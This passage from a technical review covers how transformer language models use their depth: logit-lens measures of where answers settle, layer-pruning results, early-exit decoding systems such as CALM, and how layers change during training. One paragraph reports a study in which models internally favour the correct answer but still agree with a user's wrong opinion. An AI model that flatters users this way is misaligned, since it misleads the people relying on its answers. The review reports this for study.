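| 1.5B | 28 | 0.61 / 0.61 | 0.82 / 0.07 | 0.86 / 0.86 |
| 7B | 28 | 0.43 / 0.61 | 0.86 / 0.89 | 0.89 / 0.93 |
| 14B | 48 | 0.65 / 0.65 | 0.85 / 0.83 | 0.96 / 0.94 |
| 32B | 64 | 0.73 / 0.67 | 0.91 / 0.88 | 0.94 / 0.92 |

The long-reasoning models show no consistent increase in effective depth. Their better results on hard problems seem to come from writing more tokens rather than doing more with each one. The number of layers before the transition grows from 17 in the smallest base model to 47 in the largest by the cosine measure, but their share of the model's layers changes much less.

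Hu and colleagues also report that effective depth stays about the same from HellaSwag, a test of everyday sentence completion, through GSM8K to problems from AIME, a high-school maths competition. Their results broadly support this, but in all three 14B models the cosine transition comes three to five layers later on GSM8K than on HellaSwag. It comes no later on AIME than on GSM8K, so any effect of difficulty in these models soon levels off.

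The measures disagree by much more than any of these differences. The cosine measure mostly puts the transition at around 0.6 to 0.7 of the stack, and the lens measures mostly put it between 0.85 and 0.97. For the 14B base model on GSM8K, it comes after 31, 41 or 46 of the 48 layers, depending on the measure. A transition after layer 31 leaves a third of the model's depth for refinement, but one after layer 46 leaves only two layers, and the paper's conclusion that language models underuse their layers would then have little support. The overlap threshold is also low. A share of 0.3 is one and a half tokens out of five, so for nearly the whole stack the lens's top five shares on average no more than that with the final top five, which seems too little to call the prediction settled.

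Both kinds of measure could be accurate about different things. Layers might start to reinforce a direction two-thirds of the way up and need most of the remaining third to make it dominate the output. Or the logit lens might place the transition too late because of a format mismatch. A tuned lens might help distinguish these possibilities, but Hu and colleagues did not use one. They acknowledge that their lens measures are somewhat unstable, and the 0.07 in the table is a clear example. It puts the smallest long-reasoning model's transition at the second layer on GSM8K, while the same divergence measure puts it at 0.89 of the stack on AIME.

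### Many similar layers

In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) consider three ways a model might use its depth. In compositional assembly, each layer builds more abstract features from those in earlier layers, so the model could finish processing a simple input after a few layers. In procedural assembly, the layers are small steps along a smooth path, as when a computer simulates an orbit one moment at a time. In ensemble averaging, many layers approximate much the same transformation, and their different errors partly cancel.

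To tell these apart, the researchers measured the angle by which each layer turns the stream, using about two million tokens of web text. In Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers, the middle layers turn 99.6 per cent of tokens by similar, fairly small amounts, roughly 0.45 radians (26 degrees) per layer. The other 0.4 per cent stop turning early. Those that the researchers checked were the first tokens of documents, which have no context, so they are poor examples of easy predictions that the model settled quickly. If the model stopped early on easy tokens, this group should have been much larger.

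The result shows that the upper layers keep writing to the residual stream for nearly every token, but the predictions may not keep changing. The stream can turn in directions that have little effect on the unembedding's output, and the top-ranked word can stay the same while the stream turns.

In deeper Pythia models, each layer rotates the residual stream by a smaller angle, roughly in inverse proportion to the model's depth. This is consistent with the linear maps between Qwen models, and it makes procedural assembly or averaging more likely. Updates from neighbouring layers also point in largely unrelated directions, which is hard to reconcile with the stream following a smooth path.

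More evidence comes from the loss. Liu and colleagues split it into separate terms for a model's width $w$, its number of layers $L$ and the number of training tokens $N$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{c_w}{w^{\alpha_w}} + \frac{c_L}{L^{\alpha_L}} + \frac{c_N}{N^{\alpha_N}} + \mathcal{L}_0$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_0$ is the loss that no model could avoid. They fitted the formula to 203 data points from the Chinchilla models, which DeepMind trained to study how loss depends on model size and data. The depth exponent $\alpha_L$ was 1.2 ± 0.3, or 1.1 ± 0.2 when they left two layers out of the count because the first and last behave differently from the rest. With an exponent of 1, doubling the number of layers halves the part of the loss that comes from limited depth.

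Averaging would produce this exponent. Suppose each of $L$ layers contributes an error of size about $1/L$. If the errors are independent, their sum grows only with the square root of $L$, giving a total of about $\sqrt{L} \times 1/L = 1/\sqrt{L}$, whereas errors that all pointed the same way would add up to about 1 at any depth. Near its minimum, the loss rises with the square of the error, so the loss falls as $1/L$.

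Liu and colleagues checked this with small residual networks trained to imitate a 128-layer one. When the layers of the larger network had independent weights, the exponent stayed close to 1. When its layers all shared the same weights, which creates a smooth path, the exponent approached 3 once training had converged. Before convergence it was also near 1, so the exponent rules out a smooth path only for models that have trained for long enough. They accept that some other mechanism could produce the same numbers. They also allow for a limited kind of composition, in which groups of layers have different functions and averaging happens within each group. For example, Pythia-12B uses two separate groups of layers to complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle".

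If averaging is the right explanation, a late layer has little effect because it is one of many similar layers, and the answer may still be improving at that point. Training would then favour using every layer, since each one reduces the error slightly.

### Removing several layers at once

Suppose a 32-layer model answers "Paris" rather than "Lyon". After layer 20, "Paris" is 2 points behind in the logits, but each of the 12 remaining layers adds 0.3 to its score, so it finishes 1.6 points ahead. "Paris" still wins by 1.3 if any one of those layers is skipped, but it loses by 2 if all 12 are. A test that skips one layer at a time would therefore make every late layer look dispensable, even though together they determine the answer. If the answer had settled at layer 20, skipping all 12 would leave it unchanged.

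Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) stress in *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* that, in real models, the damage from removing several layers generally does not equal the sum of the damage from removing each one, because every removal changes the input to the layers above. They also show that the choice of layers to remove depends on what one wants to preserve. When they removed seven layers of Llama 3.1 8B chosen to minimize harm to text prediction, average perplexity on three text datasets rose from about 10 to about 20. When they chose seven to protect performance on commonsense questions instead, it rose to at least 166. They conclude that redundancy is not a fixed property of a model's layers.

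Another way to test redundancy is to rearrange layers without removing any. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) compared exchanging two layers with overwriting one of them with a copy of the other. In every pair tested, the exchange disturbed the output no more than the overwriting did. So the order of the layers matters less than having both, as one would expect if similar layers each made their own contribution to an average.

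The measured effect of removing a layer also depends on how the test scores answers. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed single layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and ran MMLU in two ways. When they compared the probabilities the model gave the listed options, only the earliest layers seemed to matter. When the model had to write out its answer, removing middle and late layers also lowered accuracy substantially. On GSM8K, removing certain single layers of Qwen3-8B, including the last, cut accuracy, in some cases by 50 percentage points or more.

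Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed a quarter of the layers from several models and tried to repair the damage by fine-tuning them on answers from the intact originals. Llama-3.1-8B kept about 91 per cent of its accuracy on classification tasks. On GSM8K, its accuracy fell from 79.3 per cent to 0.9 per cent, and fine-tuning all its weights on GSM8K problems restored it only to 51.5 per cent. The shortened models also often failed at simple sums with one-digit answers, where only the first token counted, so errors building up over long answers do not fully explain the failures.

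These failures are compatible with the finding that second-half layers barely affect later tokens. Csordás and colleagues measured that effect on text that was already written, so skipping a layer could not change the words that later positions read. When a model writes its own text, late layers can greatly affect later tokens by changing which words the model chooses. A small change in probabilities can produce a wrong digit, and everything after it builds on that digit. In an example from Shrestha and colleagues, a shortened model multiplies 32 by 6, writes 364 instead of 192, and uses 364 in the next step.

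How much the late layers do also depends on a model's design and training. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) scores how fully a model uses its layers. Going from 16 to 32 layers without adding parameters lowered the score from 0.75 to 0.53. A sparser design, in which only part of the network is active for each token, raised the score back to 0.75 and improved accuracy. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) examines models that start shallow and gain layers during training. Skipping late layers hurts these models substantially more than it hurts ordinary ones, and their depth scores are higher, especially on maths. Both kinds learn to predict text, so that task alone does not determine how much the late layers do.

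## Stopping generation at an intermediate layer

Deleting a layer removes it for every token, so the layer can look necessary even if only a few hard tokens need it. Early exit instead decides separately for each token how many layers to run. The model runs up to some layer, and if the prediction there passes a check, it outputs that token and skips the remaining layers. Developers want this mainly because it makes generation faster. It is also a demanding test of whether answers have settled, because the model has to continue from each token it outputs, and an answer that only looked settled can make the later text worse.

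### Confident Adaptive Language Modeling

Researchers often compare later systems with CALM, which Schuster, Fisch and colleagues described in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (2022). CALM is built on the T5 transformer, which has one stack of layers that processes the input and another, the decoder, that generates the output. Only the decoder, which has eight layers, can stop before its last layer.

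The researchers did not train this model in the ordinary way. They read a prediction out of every decoder layer and trained on a weighted sum of the losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \omega_i \mathcal{L}_i, \quad \omega_i = \frac{i}{1 + 2 + \dots + L}$$

With eight layers, the final layer's loss gets 8/36 of the weight, or 22 per cent, and the layers below it share the other 78 per cent. CALM's model was therefore trained directly to make predictions at early layers, so its results can't show how early an ordinary model settles on an answer.

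During generation, the decoder computes a confidence score after each layer and exits if the score reaches a threshold $\lambda$. Schuster and colleagues tried three scores:

- the softmax response, which is the gap between the two highest token probabilities (0.5 if "Paris" has 0.70 and "Lyon" 0.20);
- hidden-state saturation, which is the cosine similarity between the layer's output and the previous layer's, on the theory that a vector that has stopped changing has settled;
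- a small linear classifier, trained with the rest of the model frozen, that estimates whether the layer's top token matches the final one.

An error near the start of a text does more damage than one near the end, because more tokens depend on it. CALM therefore lowers the threshold as the text grows. At token $t$ of at most $N$, it is

$$\lambda_t = 0.9\,\lambda + 0.1\, e^{-\tau t / N}$$

clipped to lie between 0 and 1, where $\tau$ sets how fast it falls. With $\lambda = 0.8$ and $\tau = 4$, the threshold starts at 0.82, reaches 0.73 halfway and ends at 0.72. Small as this change is, it gave the researchers finer control. With a fixed threshold, trying to go faster led to a sudden drop of more than 10 points in similarity to the full model's output.

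Exiting also leaves gaps. When a later token runs through layer 6, its attention needs the layer-6 inputs of all earlier tokens, and a token that exited at layer 2 has none. CALM copies that token's layer-2 vector upwards, and each skipped layer computes its keys and values from the copy. (Keys and values are the vectors that attention uses to match positions and to carry information between them.)

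Schuster and colleagues measured the harm from copying alone by using an oracle, an exit rule that relies on information a real system wouldn't have. It exited at the earliest layer whose top token matched the final layer's. On news summaries, it used an average of 1.53 of the eight layers, and the summaries scored 38.24 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference text, compared with 38.32 for the full model. When they copied the exit layer's keys and values instead of letting each layer compute its own, the score fell to 23.02.

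The last step is to choose $\lambda$. The user sets a tolerance $\delta$ for the average difference between the early-exit output and the full model's output, or for the average loss of quality against reference texts. The procedure then tries thresholds from high to low on $n$ calibration prompts. If the average difference at some threshold is $\hat{E}$, then

$$p = e^{-2n \max(0,\; \delta - \hat{E})^2}$$

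bounds the chance of measuring so small a difference when the true average is above $\delta$. With 500 prompts and a tolerance of 0.1, a measured difference of 0.04 gives $p = 0.027$ and passes at the 0.05 level, while a difference of 0.05 gives 0.082 and fails. The procedure stops at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed. (In practice the researchers use a somewhat tighter bound.) This guarantees, with 95 per cent confidence, that the average stays within the tolerance on new prompts of the same kind. A single output can still be bad.

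The table shows the average number of decoder layers used per token when the tolerance for differences from the full model's text is 0.1. The estimated speed-up of the whole model is in brackets.

| Confidence score | News summaries | English to French | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 5.73 (1.41×) | 3.35 (2.01×) | 1.65 (1.63×) |
| Hidden-state saturation | 8.00 (1.00×) | 7.68 (1.00×) | 2.00 (1.68×) |
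| Classifier | 7.16 (1.42×) | 5.50 (2.05×) | 2.59 (1.10×) |

The softmax response lets the decoder exit earliest, but it requires scoring the whole vocabulary after each layer. On summaries, this more than doubled the decoder's total arithmetic, though the hardware can do much of it in parallel. The paper's largest speed-up is 3.53×, on summaries with a quality-loss tolerance of 0.05, where the decoder used 1.73 layers per token.

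The oracle needed on average only 1.5, 1.3 and 1.2 layers on the three tasks, with almost no loss in performance. So in this model most answers were readable after a layer or two, and the difficulty was recognising when they had become readable.

### Correct in the middle, wrong at the end

Stopping early can improve an answer. *Shallow-Deep Networks* (Kaya, Hong and Dumitras, 2018) uses the term "overthinking" for a network that reaches a correct prediction before its last layer. The later layers usually only waste computation, but sometimes they replace the correct prediction with a wrong one.

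One study attached six small classifiers to the intermediate layers of image networks and, in one version of the experiment, trained only those classifiers. VGG-16 classified 59 per cent of the images in Tiny ImageNet correctly. For 75 per cent, at least one of the seven predictions (six intermediate and one final) was correct. The gap between these figures exaggerates the harm done by later layers, because the higher figure assumes that someone who already knows the answer picks the best of the seven predictions. Seven imperfect classifiers would beat one by this standard even if the later layers did no harm. When the exit was chosen by the network's confidence instead, accuracy rose from 58.6 to 60.4 per cent at best.

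Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, looked for harmful overthinking in eleven language models. They compared the wrongly labelled prompts described in the section on readouts with correctly labelled ones. Accuracy was similar with both in the early layers, then diverged at what the paper calls a critical layer, where accuracy with wrong labels fell. In GPT-J this happened between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets.

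When the examples in the prompt had wrong labels, zeroing all of GPT-J's layers after layer 16 raised its accuracy from 37.4 to 47.7 per cent. With correct labels, its accuracy fell only from 65.5 to 64.0 per cent. Zeroing just the attention in those layers worked almost as well, while zeroing just the MLPs had very little effect. The late attention layers seem to copy the wrong labels from the examples. The same treatment raised accuracy by less than three points in GPT2-XL and less than one in GPT-NeoX, which is within the margin of error.

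Training probably would not penalize the late layers for making the answer false, because the false answer is a better prediction of the text. If a text contains ten reviews mislabelled in the same way, the next one will probably be mislabelled too, so copying the pattern lowers the loss.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) later found mixed results when it applied the logit lens to prompts in which a user states a wrong opinion. In Gemma-2-2B-IT, the signal for the correct answer peaked 73 per cent of the way through the layers, at more than twice its final strength. Mistral-7B had a similar peak, but only at 94 per cent of its depth. In Llama-3.1-70B, the signal kept rising to the last layer. The models differ in both family and size, so the comparison cannot show which of the two matters.

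### Exits in newer language models

Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* that recent models offer less opportunity for early exit than older ones. Their basic measure is layer-to-final similarity, the cosine similarity between an intermediate layer and the last. They compute it for hidden states and for the logits from the model's own unembedding, and they also measure the overlap between the two layers' top ten tokens. In most of the models they plot, similarity stays low for much of the stack and rises near the end.

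Their early-exit adaptability score combines similarity with the share of layers that an exit would skip. With $\tilde{S}_l$ for the similarity at layer $l$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, it is

$$\text{EAS} = \frac{1}{L-1} \sum_{l=1}^{L-1} \tilde{S}_l^{\,\alpha} \left(\frac{L-l}{L}\right)^{1-\alpha}$$

The paper gives no value for $\alpha$, which makes the scores hard to interpret. If $\alpha$ is ½ and the rescaling sends −1 to 0 and 1 to 1, a 32-layer model would score 0.67 with perfect similarity at every layer, and still 0.47 if its intermediate logits had zero similarity to the final ones.

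Wei and colleagues also ran an oracle that computes all the layers at each step, finds the earliest one whose logits are similar enough to the final logits, and outputs that layer's top token. For each model and dataset, they chose the similarity threshold that skipped the most layers while lowering accuracy by at most five percentage points.

| Model | Year | Adaptability score | Layers skipped on MMLU (%) | Layers skipped on GSM8K (%) |
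|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 2023 | 0.52 | 4.69 | 2.13 |
| Llama3-8B | 2024 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Llama4-Scout | 2025 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2024 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2025 | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2025 | 0.59 | 7.26 | 4.48 |

These savings are tiny. Llama2-7B has 32 layers, so skipping 4.69 per cent of them saves one and a half layers per token. Llama3-8B also has 32 layers and saves about one layer every 17 tokens.

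The decline across generations is less clear. The Llama models fit it, with scores dropping after Llama 2 and staying between 0.44 and 0.47 since. Gemma3, Ministral3-8B and Nemotron-Cascade-8B, all recent, score between 0.42 and 0.44. But the Qwen scores rise from 0.36 for Qwen2-7B to 0.41 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.51 for Qwen3-8B, which is about level with Llama2-7B. GPT-OSS-20B has the highest score of all 19 models, including two trained for early exit, and skips the most layers, although the paper otherwise finds sparse mixture-of-experts models like it less suitable for early exit. The paper also reports less room for early exit later in pretraining and after instruction tuning, but the models in the table differ in many other ways too.

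The score is also a poor predictor of how many layers a model skips. Llama2-7B and Qwen3-8B have scores 0.01 apart, but on MMLU one skips nearly fifty times as many layers as the other.

The samples have only 100 prompts per dataset, so the accuracy allowance is five questions, and one or two answers can decide which threshold qualifies. Qwen2-7B got only 24 per cent on MMLU with all its layers, about the same as guessing among four options. The prompt or the method of extracting answers may not have suited it, so its zero on MMLU is weak evidence about whether it settles answers early.

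A different rule could skip more layers than the oracle that Wei and colleagues call an upper bound. Two layers can agree on the prediction and still have dissimilar logits. For example, the logits (2, 1, 0) and (12, 11, 10) give identical probabilities, because softmax ignores a constant added to every score, but their cosine similarity is 0.82, which is below the threshold for every model in the table except Llama2-7B. An oracle that exited at the first layer with the right top token, as CALM's did, would leave the output unchanged, because this procedure recomputes every layer at each step and so has no missing states to fill in.

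Hu's logit-lens results from the first section imply that such an oracle could skip at least a sixth of all layers in Llama-3.1-8B, though repetitive text may have inflated that figure. Gpt-oss-20B settled latest of six models by Hu's measure, but Wei and colleagues rank it first. Their plots help explain the difference. The model's logits as a whole resemble the final ones from early on, while its top tokens keep changing order.

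### Exits with trained readouts

The oracle relies on the logit lens, so it can miss an answer that a layer holds in a format the unembedding cannot read. In *One Size Does Not Fit All* (Kaplan, 2026), the plain unembedding gave an acceptable token at most 1.4 per cent of the time halfway up Qwen2.5-0.5B, while a trained linear map gave one 61 to 78 per cent of the time. A token counts as acceptable if it is among the likeliest tokens that together hold 90 per cent of the final layer's probability, which is looser than matching the top token. Replacing the map with a small neural network barely helped, so the remaining errors probably occur because the layer does not yet have the information.

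An oracle's results also depend on the quality of the readouts. Shen and Zou (2026), in *River-LLM*, gave Llama 3.2 1B trained exit layers and let each token leave at the first one whose prediction matched the final prediction. They estimate that this could make the model 3.3 times faster on GSM8K, with a 6 per cent drop in accuracy, if choosing the exit and filling the gaps left by skipped layers took no time.

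Kaplan's system works without an oracle. It keeps the model frozen and lets a token exit at the halfway layer when the readout gives its top choice a high enough probability. In Qwen2.5-7B, with a threshold of 0.85, 60 per cent of tokens in answers to arithmetic word problems exited early, as did 26 per cent in explanations of everyday phenomena. The estimated speed-ups ranged from 1.13× to 1.38×, and reached 1.59× for Llama-3.1-8B. So the readout can predict many of an ordinary model's tokens at the halfway layer with some confidence.

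Then Kaplan checked the arithmetic. Each model had solved all 60 test problems with its full stack.

| Model | Correct with threshold 0.7 | Tokens exiting (%) | Correct with threshold 0.85 | Tokens exiting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10 of 60 | 55 | 11 of 60 | 46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12 of 60 | 69 | 34 of 60 | 57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28 of 60 | 78 | 40 of 60 | 74 |

At the lower threshold, 87 per cent of the tokens Qwen2.5-7B produced at an intermediate layer on arithmetic prompts were acceptable, the highest rate among seven kinds of prompt. Most of a worked solution is predictable phrasing, and Kaplan estimates that only about five tokens in two hundred contain the answer. When asked for the mileage of a car that goes 75 miles on 5 gallons, the system wrote a plausible introduction and then "Miles: 1000", a figure that appears nowhere in the question. Average agreement per token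 can therefore be high even when the model needs its upper layers to get the answer right.

Running some tokens through all the layers keeps the text close to what the full model would write, so the share of tokens that can safely exit early depends on how many others run through every layer. When Kaplan made a 24-layer model produce every token from layer 12, the text stayed coherent for about eight tokens. Retraining the readout on the system's own faulty output extended this only to nine.

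Hidden-state saturation did as badly here as in most of CALM's tests. Its rank correlation with whether a token was acceptable was between −0.12 and 0.11, so a hidden state that has nearly stopped changing doesn't indicate that the answer is ready.

Other systems that add exits to trained models have made modest gains. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) trained an exit head at layer 15 of the 32-layer Mistral 7B, raising its agreement with the model's final top token from 5.5 to 30.2 per cent. The most cautious exit rule saved 6.4 per cent of the computation but raised perplexity from 11.3 to 15.6. Longer fine-tuning on three models brought agreement to between 35 and 53 per cent. *TIDE* (Jaber and Jaber, 2026) added small routers to an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and increased throughput by 6.6 per cent. While the model processed its prompt, 95 per cent of tokens exited at layer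 31 of 32.

In Shen and Zou's own system, Llama 3.1 8B exits after about three of its 32 layers on average and runs more than 1.7 times as fast. However, a token that "exits" still passes through compressed copies of all the remaining layers, with weights stored in 4 bits. Compressing the whole model, with no exits, was slightly faster but less accurate. The low exit depth means that rough versions of the later layers are often good enough, but it isn't evidence either way on whether the answer has settled by layer 3.

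Even a model trained for early exit can lose accuracy when tokens exit early. Liu, Alexander and colleagues tested a LayerSkip version of Llama-2-13B in *Batched Early-Exit LLM Inference Done Right with DREX* (2025). When about half the tokens exited after layer 15 of 40, the model's GSM8K score fell from 26.4 to 21.6 per cent.

Training can nonetheless make a model's exits much earlier. *LEAP* (2026) compared two versions of MiniLM, a 12-layer model that turns text into vectors. In the version pretrained for early exit, 91.9 per cent of inputs met the exit criterion at layer 7, compared with none in the ordinary version.

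Lorenc, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *N-vium*, trained language models from scratch to draw each token from one of several exits, with a learned router selecting the exit. Their largest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, generated text 57.9 per cent faster than an ordinary transformer of the same size, with no loss in perplexity. It still runs the layers above an exit, but a little later, alongside the following tokens, so that those tokens can attend to a complete set of keys and values. The model can therefore produce a token at an intermediate layer and still use the upper layers' output for that position when predicting later tokens.

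## Following language models through their training checkpoints

Checkpoints of one model differ only in how long the model has trained, so comparing them can isolate the effect of training. This is rarely possible with finished models, which also differ in size, design and data. Most of the work uses Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published checkpoints from throughout 143,000 training steps.

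If training pushed models to settle answers in early layers, settling should move earlier as training went on, or at least not later. The published measurements mostly suggest the opposite. During training, the middle layers become less like the output, the last layer makes a larger change, and layers come to depend more on one another. But these are measurements of the residual stream or of the damage from removing part of the model, and it is hard to infer from them that answers settle later.

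### The middle layers move away from the output

Wei and colleagues measured how similar each layer's state is to the final state in Pythia-12B at several stages of pretraining. Early in training, similarity rises with depth in a nearly straight line. As training continues, similarity drops in the middle layers, and by step 143,000 they form a low plateau, so most of the approach to the final state happens near the top. The researchers conclude that training concentrates the important decisions in the last layers and makes early exit less reliable. They examined only Pythia this way and caution against generalising from it. A similar trend may also appear across model generations. Elhoushi and colleagues found that the early layers of Llama 3 models had perplexities two or three orders of magnitude higher than those of Llama 2, which trained on much less text but differs in other ways too.

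Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, followed Pythia-410M from step 1 to step 143,000 with measures that make no reference to the final layer. One of them, prompt entropy, describes how widely the vectors for a prompt's tokens spread out at a given layer. It starts from the eigenvalues of the matrix of inner products between those vectors. With $p_i$ for each eigenvalue's share of the total, the entropy is

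$$S = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Prompt entropy is 0 if all the token vectors lie along one line and $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ if they spread evenly over four directions. During training, it fell steadily in the middle layers, and the path from one token's vector to the next became smoother there. The earliest layers hardly changed after the initial phase.

The middle layers hold useful information despite their low entropy. Skean and colleagues tested every layer's vectors as summaries of a text on 32 tasks, such as classification and clustering, and on nearly every task some intermediate layer beat the last one. The dip in entropy was much weaker in BERT, which learns to fill in missing words from the text on both sides. So the middle layers of a model like Pythia may drift away from the output because they are getting better at something other than predicting the next token.

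### A growing jump at the last layer

Shibata, Yano and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining*, measured how far each layer turns the residual stream. They define the displacement at layer $l$ as

$$\Psi_l = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - \cos(h_{l-1}, h_l)\big)$$

which is 0 if the layer leaves the stream's direction alone, 0.5 if it turns it by a right angle and 1 if it reverses it. The jump rate then adds up the increases in displacement from layer $l$ to the top:

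$$\zeta_l = 100 \sum_{k=l}^{L} \max(0,\; \Psi_k - \Psi_{k-1})$$

In a 30-layer model that the researchers trained themselves, the last three displacements were 0.0143, 0.0237 and 0.0758. The jump rate at the last layer is therefore 100 × (0.0758 − 0.0237) = 5.21, and starting the sum one layer lower raises it to 6.15. The last two displacements correspond to turns of about 18 and 32 degrees.

They found a pronounced jump at or near the last layer in open models from the Llama, Gemma, DeepSeek and Qwen families. They could also follow the jump's growth during training in Pythia and OLMo. The table shows the jump rate at the last layer after each listed fraction of the training steps.

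| Share of training steps | Pythia-1B | Pythia-12B | OLMo-1B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.03 | 1.10 | 6.06 | 4.94 |
| 40% | 2.79 | 2.23 | 7.84 | 6.40 |
| 60% | 5.37 | 4.55 | 8.84 | 7.63 |
| 80% | 10.4 | 9.11 | 10.3 | 9.14 |
| 100% | 11.2 | 10.0 | 11.9 | 10.3 |

The jump grows at every stage in all four models. To find out what drives it, the researchers trained two 170-million-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, but used a smaller batch size for one, so that it took 200,000 steps instead of 20,000. The model with more steps had a jump rate of 7.24, and the other had a rate of 1.93. So the jump depends on how training processes the text as well as on how much text there is. Smaller batches also make each update noisier, and this experiment can't separate the effect of noisier updates from the effect of more updates. The number of updates can't be the whole explanation,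 because OLMo's runs took roughly four to five times as many steps as Pythia's, yet all four models finished with jump rates between 10 and 12.

Shibata and colleagues suspect that the last layer does work that the middle layers left unfinished. It may instead have a fixed function. In the Pythia models that Liu and colleagues examined, the first and last layers, unlike those in between, turn the residual stream by similarly large angles regardless of the model's depth. Liu and colleagues suggest that these two layers perform functions that don't depend on depth. The last layer's function could plausibly be to convert the stream into the form that the unembedding needs.

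### After instruction tuning

Wei and colleagues also compared the base version of Qwen3-4B with an instruction-tuned version, which had been trained further to follow requests. In the tuned version, the intermediate logits came to resemble the final ones at later layers than in the base version. They attribute this to instruction tuning optimising the final output directly. But pretraining does that too, so this doesn't explain why the resemblance should appear later after tuning.

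The middle layers may have changed less than this suggests. *Represented but misread* (2026) trained probes to detect authorship from a model's internal vectors, then moved the probes between base and post-trained versions of the same models. Averaged across models, the move reduced $d'$, the separation between two groups in standard deviations, by at most 0.15 at any depth. Post-training seems to have changed how the models used this information more than whether they had it, although at the last token position the probes did somewhat worse after post-training in four of the six model families, on at least one set of texts. Belrose and colleagues found similar transfer for predictions. A tuned lens trained on LLaMA also worked on Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned from it, with a performance loss of no more than 0.3 bits per byte.

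Instruction tuning doesn't necessarily enlarge the jump either. In Shibata and colleagues' largest model, the jump was 5.21 before tuning and 5.14 after. So the delay in Qwen3-4B still lacks a good explanation, though it may not need a general one, since it comes from one small model.

### Layers that work only together

A stack of layers could in principle behave like a committee, in which each member makes its own correction and ignores the others. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, devised a way to measure how far a model is from this. Take two layers, $i$ and then $j$. Running both on a stream $h$ gives

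$$h + g_i(h) + g_j\big(h + g_i(h)\big)$$

Layer $j$ receives a stream that already contains layer $i$'s update. Without layer $i$ it would have added $g_j(h)$, so the difference that layer $i$ makes to it is

$$U_{ij}(h) = g_j\big(h + g_i(h)\big) - g_j(h)$$

Kim and Lim call this the connected component, the part of the computation that appears only when both layers are present. Suppose the stream is the single number 2, layer $i$ adds 1, and layer $j$ adds half of whatever it receives. With layer $i$ present, layer $j$ receives 3 and adds 1.5. Without layer $i$, it receives 2 and adds 1. The connected component is the difference, 0.5. If layer $j$ added the same amount whatever it received, the connected component would be 0.

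Running every combination of the two layers gives the same answer. Both layers together give 4.5, each alone gives 3, and neither gives 2, so the result is 4.5 − 3 − 3 + 2 = 0.5. This method also works for longer sequences of layers. For three layers, it runs all eight subsets, then subtracts everything that single layers and pairs account for from the result with all three, which leaves the part that needs all three. Kim and Lim did this for windows of two to six neighbouring layers. A window of six takes 64 runs. They then divided the length of the result by the length of the update that the window's last layer writes, which in the example is 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.33. This ratio can exceed 1, so it is not a share of the update.

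The table shows the average ratio at the first and last checkpoints studied. For Pythia, the first is the untrained network and the last is step 64,000, a little under halfway through training. For OLMo and Amber, the first is the earliest published checkpoint.

| Model | Two layers | Three layers | Six layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.35 → 0.62 | 0.14 → 0.54 | 0.02 → 0.98 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.43 → 0.69 | 0.21 → 0.66 | 0.06 → 1.38 |
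| Pythia-1.4B | 0.35 → 0.58 | 0.14 → 0.52 | 0.02 → 1.23 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.30 → 0.55 | 0.11 → 0.48 | 0.02 → 0.81 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.30 → 0.54 | 0.11 → 0.54 | 0.02 → 1.40 |
| OLMo-1B | 0.39 → 0.80 | 0.19 → 0.74 | 0.07 → 1.08 |
| Amber-7B | 0.30 → 0.52 | 0.12 → 0.36 | 0.03 → 0.37 |

With windows of four and five included, the ratio rose in all 35 combinations of model and window size, by factors ranging from 1.62 to 64. In Pythia-1.4B, the ratio changed little until the model had trained on 2.1 billion tokens, about 0.7 per cent of the total, and then began to rise for every window size.

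Larger layer updates probably account for some of this growth, especially in the longer windows. Kim and Lim acknowledge that their ratio does not correct for the size of the earlier layers' updates. In a toy model where each layer only adds a fixed fraction $a$ of the stream back to the stream, the ratio for a window of $k$ layers is $(a/(1+a))^{k-1}$. Raising $a$ from 0.5 to 1 multiplies the two-layer ratio by 1.5 and the six-layer ratio by 7.6, without any learned interaction between layers. But larger updates can't easily account for all of the growth, because the toy model's ratio always falls as windows get longer, while in most of the trained models the six-layer ratio is higher than the two-layer one.

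To test whether the connected component affects predictions, the researchers subtracted it from the stream just after the window's last layer and ran the remaining layers. For comparison, they subtracted a random vector of the same length at the same place. Removing the connected component raised perplexity more in all 35 cases. For three-layer windows in Pythia-6.9B, it multiplied perplexity by 809, while the random vector only doubled it. In Amber-7B the difference was small throughout. For four-layer windows, perplexity rose by a factor of 1.1 with the connected component removed and 1.04 with the random vector. A random vector is a weak baseline, since most directions in a space of a thousand or more dimensions presumably have little effect on later layers. The test therefore shows that the component matters, but not that it matters more than other learned parts of an update.

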